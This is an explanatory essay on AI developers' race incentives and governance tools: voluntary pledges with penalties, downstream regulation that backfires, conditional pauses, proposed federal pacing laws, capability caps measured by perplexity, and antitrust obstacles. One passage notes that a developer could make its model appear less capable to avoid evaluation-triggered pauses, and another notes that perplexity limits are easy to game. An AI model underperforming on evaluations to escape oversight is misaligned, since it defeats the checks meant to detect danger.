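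Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade associations' codes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). Codes without credible sanctions tended to attract the worse polluters. A forestry code whose association expelled members for non-compliance did not have this problem.

Like the early Responsible Care, the White House Accord has no penalties, so signing it is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether the accord had failed. King and Lenox had years of emissions data from members and non-members, but there is no comparable public record of the tests AI developers run or skip.

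### Penalties only for those who pledge

A safety code can be voluntary and still have penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a system that punishes only developers who promise to be safe and then break the promise.

Two developers race to complete 100 steps and win a prize of 10,000. Each round, a safe developer takes one step and pays 1. An unsafe developer takes 1.5 steps and pays nothing, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned. The two also share a market income of 4 each round in proportion to their speed. This table shows a developer's average payoff per round, including its share of the prize, if an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of disaster.

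| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

If both developers are safe, they split the prize, and each earns 50 a round from it plus 1 from the market after costs, for a total of 51. If only one is unsafe, it finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round. Market income adds 2.4, and the chance of disaster halves the total to 76.2. The developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two runners in the doping game.

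Whether a safety rule helps depends on the size of the risk. Below a risk of about 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Above about 78%, safety spreads without any rule, because developers copy whoever earns most. It is only between those levels that developers choose to be unsafe even though they would all gain from safety. A regulator that punishes every unsafe developer can therefore do harm when the risk is low, and it may not know the risk in advance.

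In the version with pledges, developers can first pledge to be safe, and the pledge holds only if both accept. If one then breaks it, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. In one case the penalty cuts the cheating developer's speed from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, so it falls behind a safe developer. A developer that openly refuses to pledge faces no penalty.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers in which successful strategies spread. When the risk was low, most developers refused to pledge and took risks. In much of the middle range, the most common strategy was to make a pledge, keep it and punish developers who broke theirs. When the risk was high, most developers acted safely without pledging. When punishment was weak, some developers who broke their pledges survived, as the experience of Responsible Care would lead one to expect.

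In the middle range, refusing to pledge leaves a developer worse off even though nobody punishes it, because developers who pledge act safely only towards others who pledge. A developer who refuses therefore faces an unsafe rival and gets 38.5, while two developers who keep a pledge get 51 each. If the safe developers acted safely towards everyone, a refuser would get 76.2 and nobody would have a reason to sign.

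California's SB 53 has only half of this system. It can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for leaving promises out of it. This gives developers that promise less an advantage over rivals that promise more, and so discourages promises.

Developers in the model can be safe with one rival and unsafe with another, but this is hard for a real company to copy because it releases the same AI system into a market that contains both. One developer's refusal to commit to safety could then release all the others from their promises. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers to future work. Their measure of what is best for society also counts only the developers' payoffs, so the people a disaster would harm might take a very different view of the low-risk races in which Han and colleagues favour unsafe development.

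### A weak rule in the wrong place

Regulators can more easily reach companies that use AI models than a foreign company that trains them. But putting all the duties on the companies that use the models could make AI less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025).

In the paper's model, an upstream company builds a general AI model and a downstream company adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each can add safety, at a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds, so sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it to one company. The product's revenue equals its final level of safety. The paper uses these costs and this revenue in its main example, and the table also assumes that the companies split the revenue equally.

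| Minimum safety level | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Final safety | Profits (upstream, downstream) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188, 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the downstream company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245, 0.005 |
| 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. If the law then requires the downstream company to bring the total to 0.49, the upstream company can stop working on safety, because its partner must make up the difference. The downstream company does all the safety work for almost no profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

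The fall in safety is small here, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. With the same costs, a minimum of 0.38 would cut final safety from 0.5 to 0.38. If the minimum were below 0.375, the upstream company would earn more by continuing to contribute, so the rule would have no effect. A minimum above 0.5 cannot reduce safety, because it is higher than the level the companies would have chosen without a rule.

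Minimum levels for both companies double the product's safety and raise both profits. The companies could not have achieved this with a simple promise, because once the upstream company had done its share, the downstream company would have earned more by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they don't, the upstream company has little reason to add safety, so there is less of it for a downstream rule to remove. The danger is therefore greatest for ordinary failures, such as a medical system that gives bad advice, and smaller for harms to people other than the customers.

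### Pausing once rivals have joined

A developer could also promise to be careful only if enough rivals make the same promise. Environmental treaties often work this way. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55% of emissions, had joined.

Suppose five developers are equally advanced. If all five pause, each gains 20 because the danger is lower, but each developer that carries on reduces the gain of those that pause by 10. A developer that pauses alone therefore loses 20. If a promise to pause takes effect only once four have signed, each signatory then gains at least 10. The fifth might still stay out, because it could gain 30 instead of 20 by carrying on while the others paused. If all five must sign, staying out ends the pause for everyone, so each has a reason to join, but one reckless developer can block the whole agreement.

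In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked every developer to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would. Anthropic's offer addresses that problem, though its wording, "we expect that we would", is weaker than a commitment.

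The most detailed scheme comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose proposal Felstead summarises. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Because a test result starts the pause, no developer has to persuade its rivals to stop. But a developer that expects to fail has a reason to avoid the test or make its model appear less capable, so the scheme needs evaluators with access inside the company.

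### Amodei's proposed law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would make much of this compulsory for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block training it considered too risky, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

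Because of the waiting period, it matters that the law would bind everyone. In Gan's model, a developer that waited 90 days three times while an equal rival never waited would have only about a one-in-three chance of winning. If both waited, neither would lose ground to the other.

Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum states could exceed in most areas and that does not protect companies that comply from lawsuits. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had accepted that a federal law could override the states on the specific safety matters that law covered. Under the newer position, more regulators could act if federal enforcement were weak.

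Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's September plan, arguing that the AI industry should not police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so its moral concerns and financial interests could not be fully aligned. A law with real penalties would answer much of this criticism, but not all of it, because Anthropic would still have helped to choose the rules.

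Amodei also argues that a careful company can raise standards at other companies. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. If this works, competition for staff rewards caution even where customers do not. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The larger objection is that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, so getting competitors to match them does not justify the faster capabilities race that comes with it. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field.

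Anthropic says it has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed training.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

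A shared limit addresses the main weakness of safety tests in Gan's model, where audits alone led developers to race harder. The leader would reach the limit first and have to wait while the others caught up. That could improve safety if it made racing pointless. But a careful leader would lose its advantage over careless rivals, and any developer outside the agreement could overtake them all.

Everyone would also need to measure capability in the same way. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and developers already use it.

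But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model far better at hacking without improving its perplexity. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) objects that perplexity misses much of a model's ability, is easy to game, and would push developers to do more of this training. A careless developer could then stay within the limit and still build the more dangerous model.

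### Is it legal for developers to slow down together?

A company that agrees with its rivals to slow down may also be breaking American antitrust law. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason, but agreements to limit output are usually illegal whatever their purpose. Felstead explains that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

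A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

The legal risk depends on the type of pause. A developer that stops on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. A formal agreement among developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

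On 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

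Whatever its merits, the suit shows how antitrust law can add to the burden on careful developers, because a company that simply races gives nobody grounds for such a claim. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes antitrust scrutiny as a real concern inside the leading developers.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

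It is reasonable to be suspicious of an agreement to slow down, since it could also protect the leaders' profits. Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Several suggested that companies describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. An article in Lawfare proposes legal protection for safety cooperation, modelled on an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

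Official guidance would help less than it seems to, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, those that stopped would be obeying it rather than conspiring. This gives Amodei's proposal an advantage over limits that developers agree on among themselves. A statute could also bind a developer that would never have signed an agreement, at least if it operates in the United States. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with such domestic rules without waiting for an international agreement.
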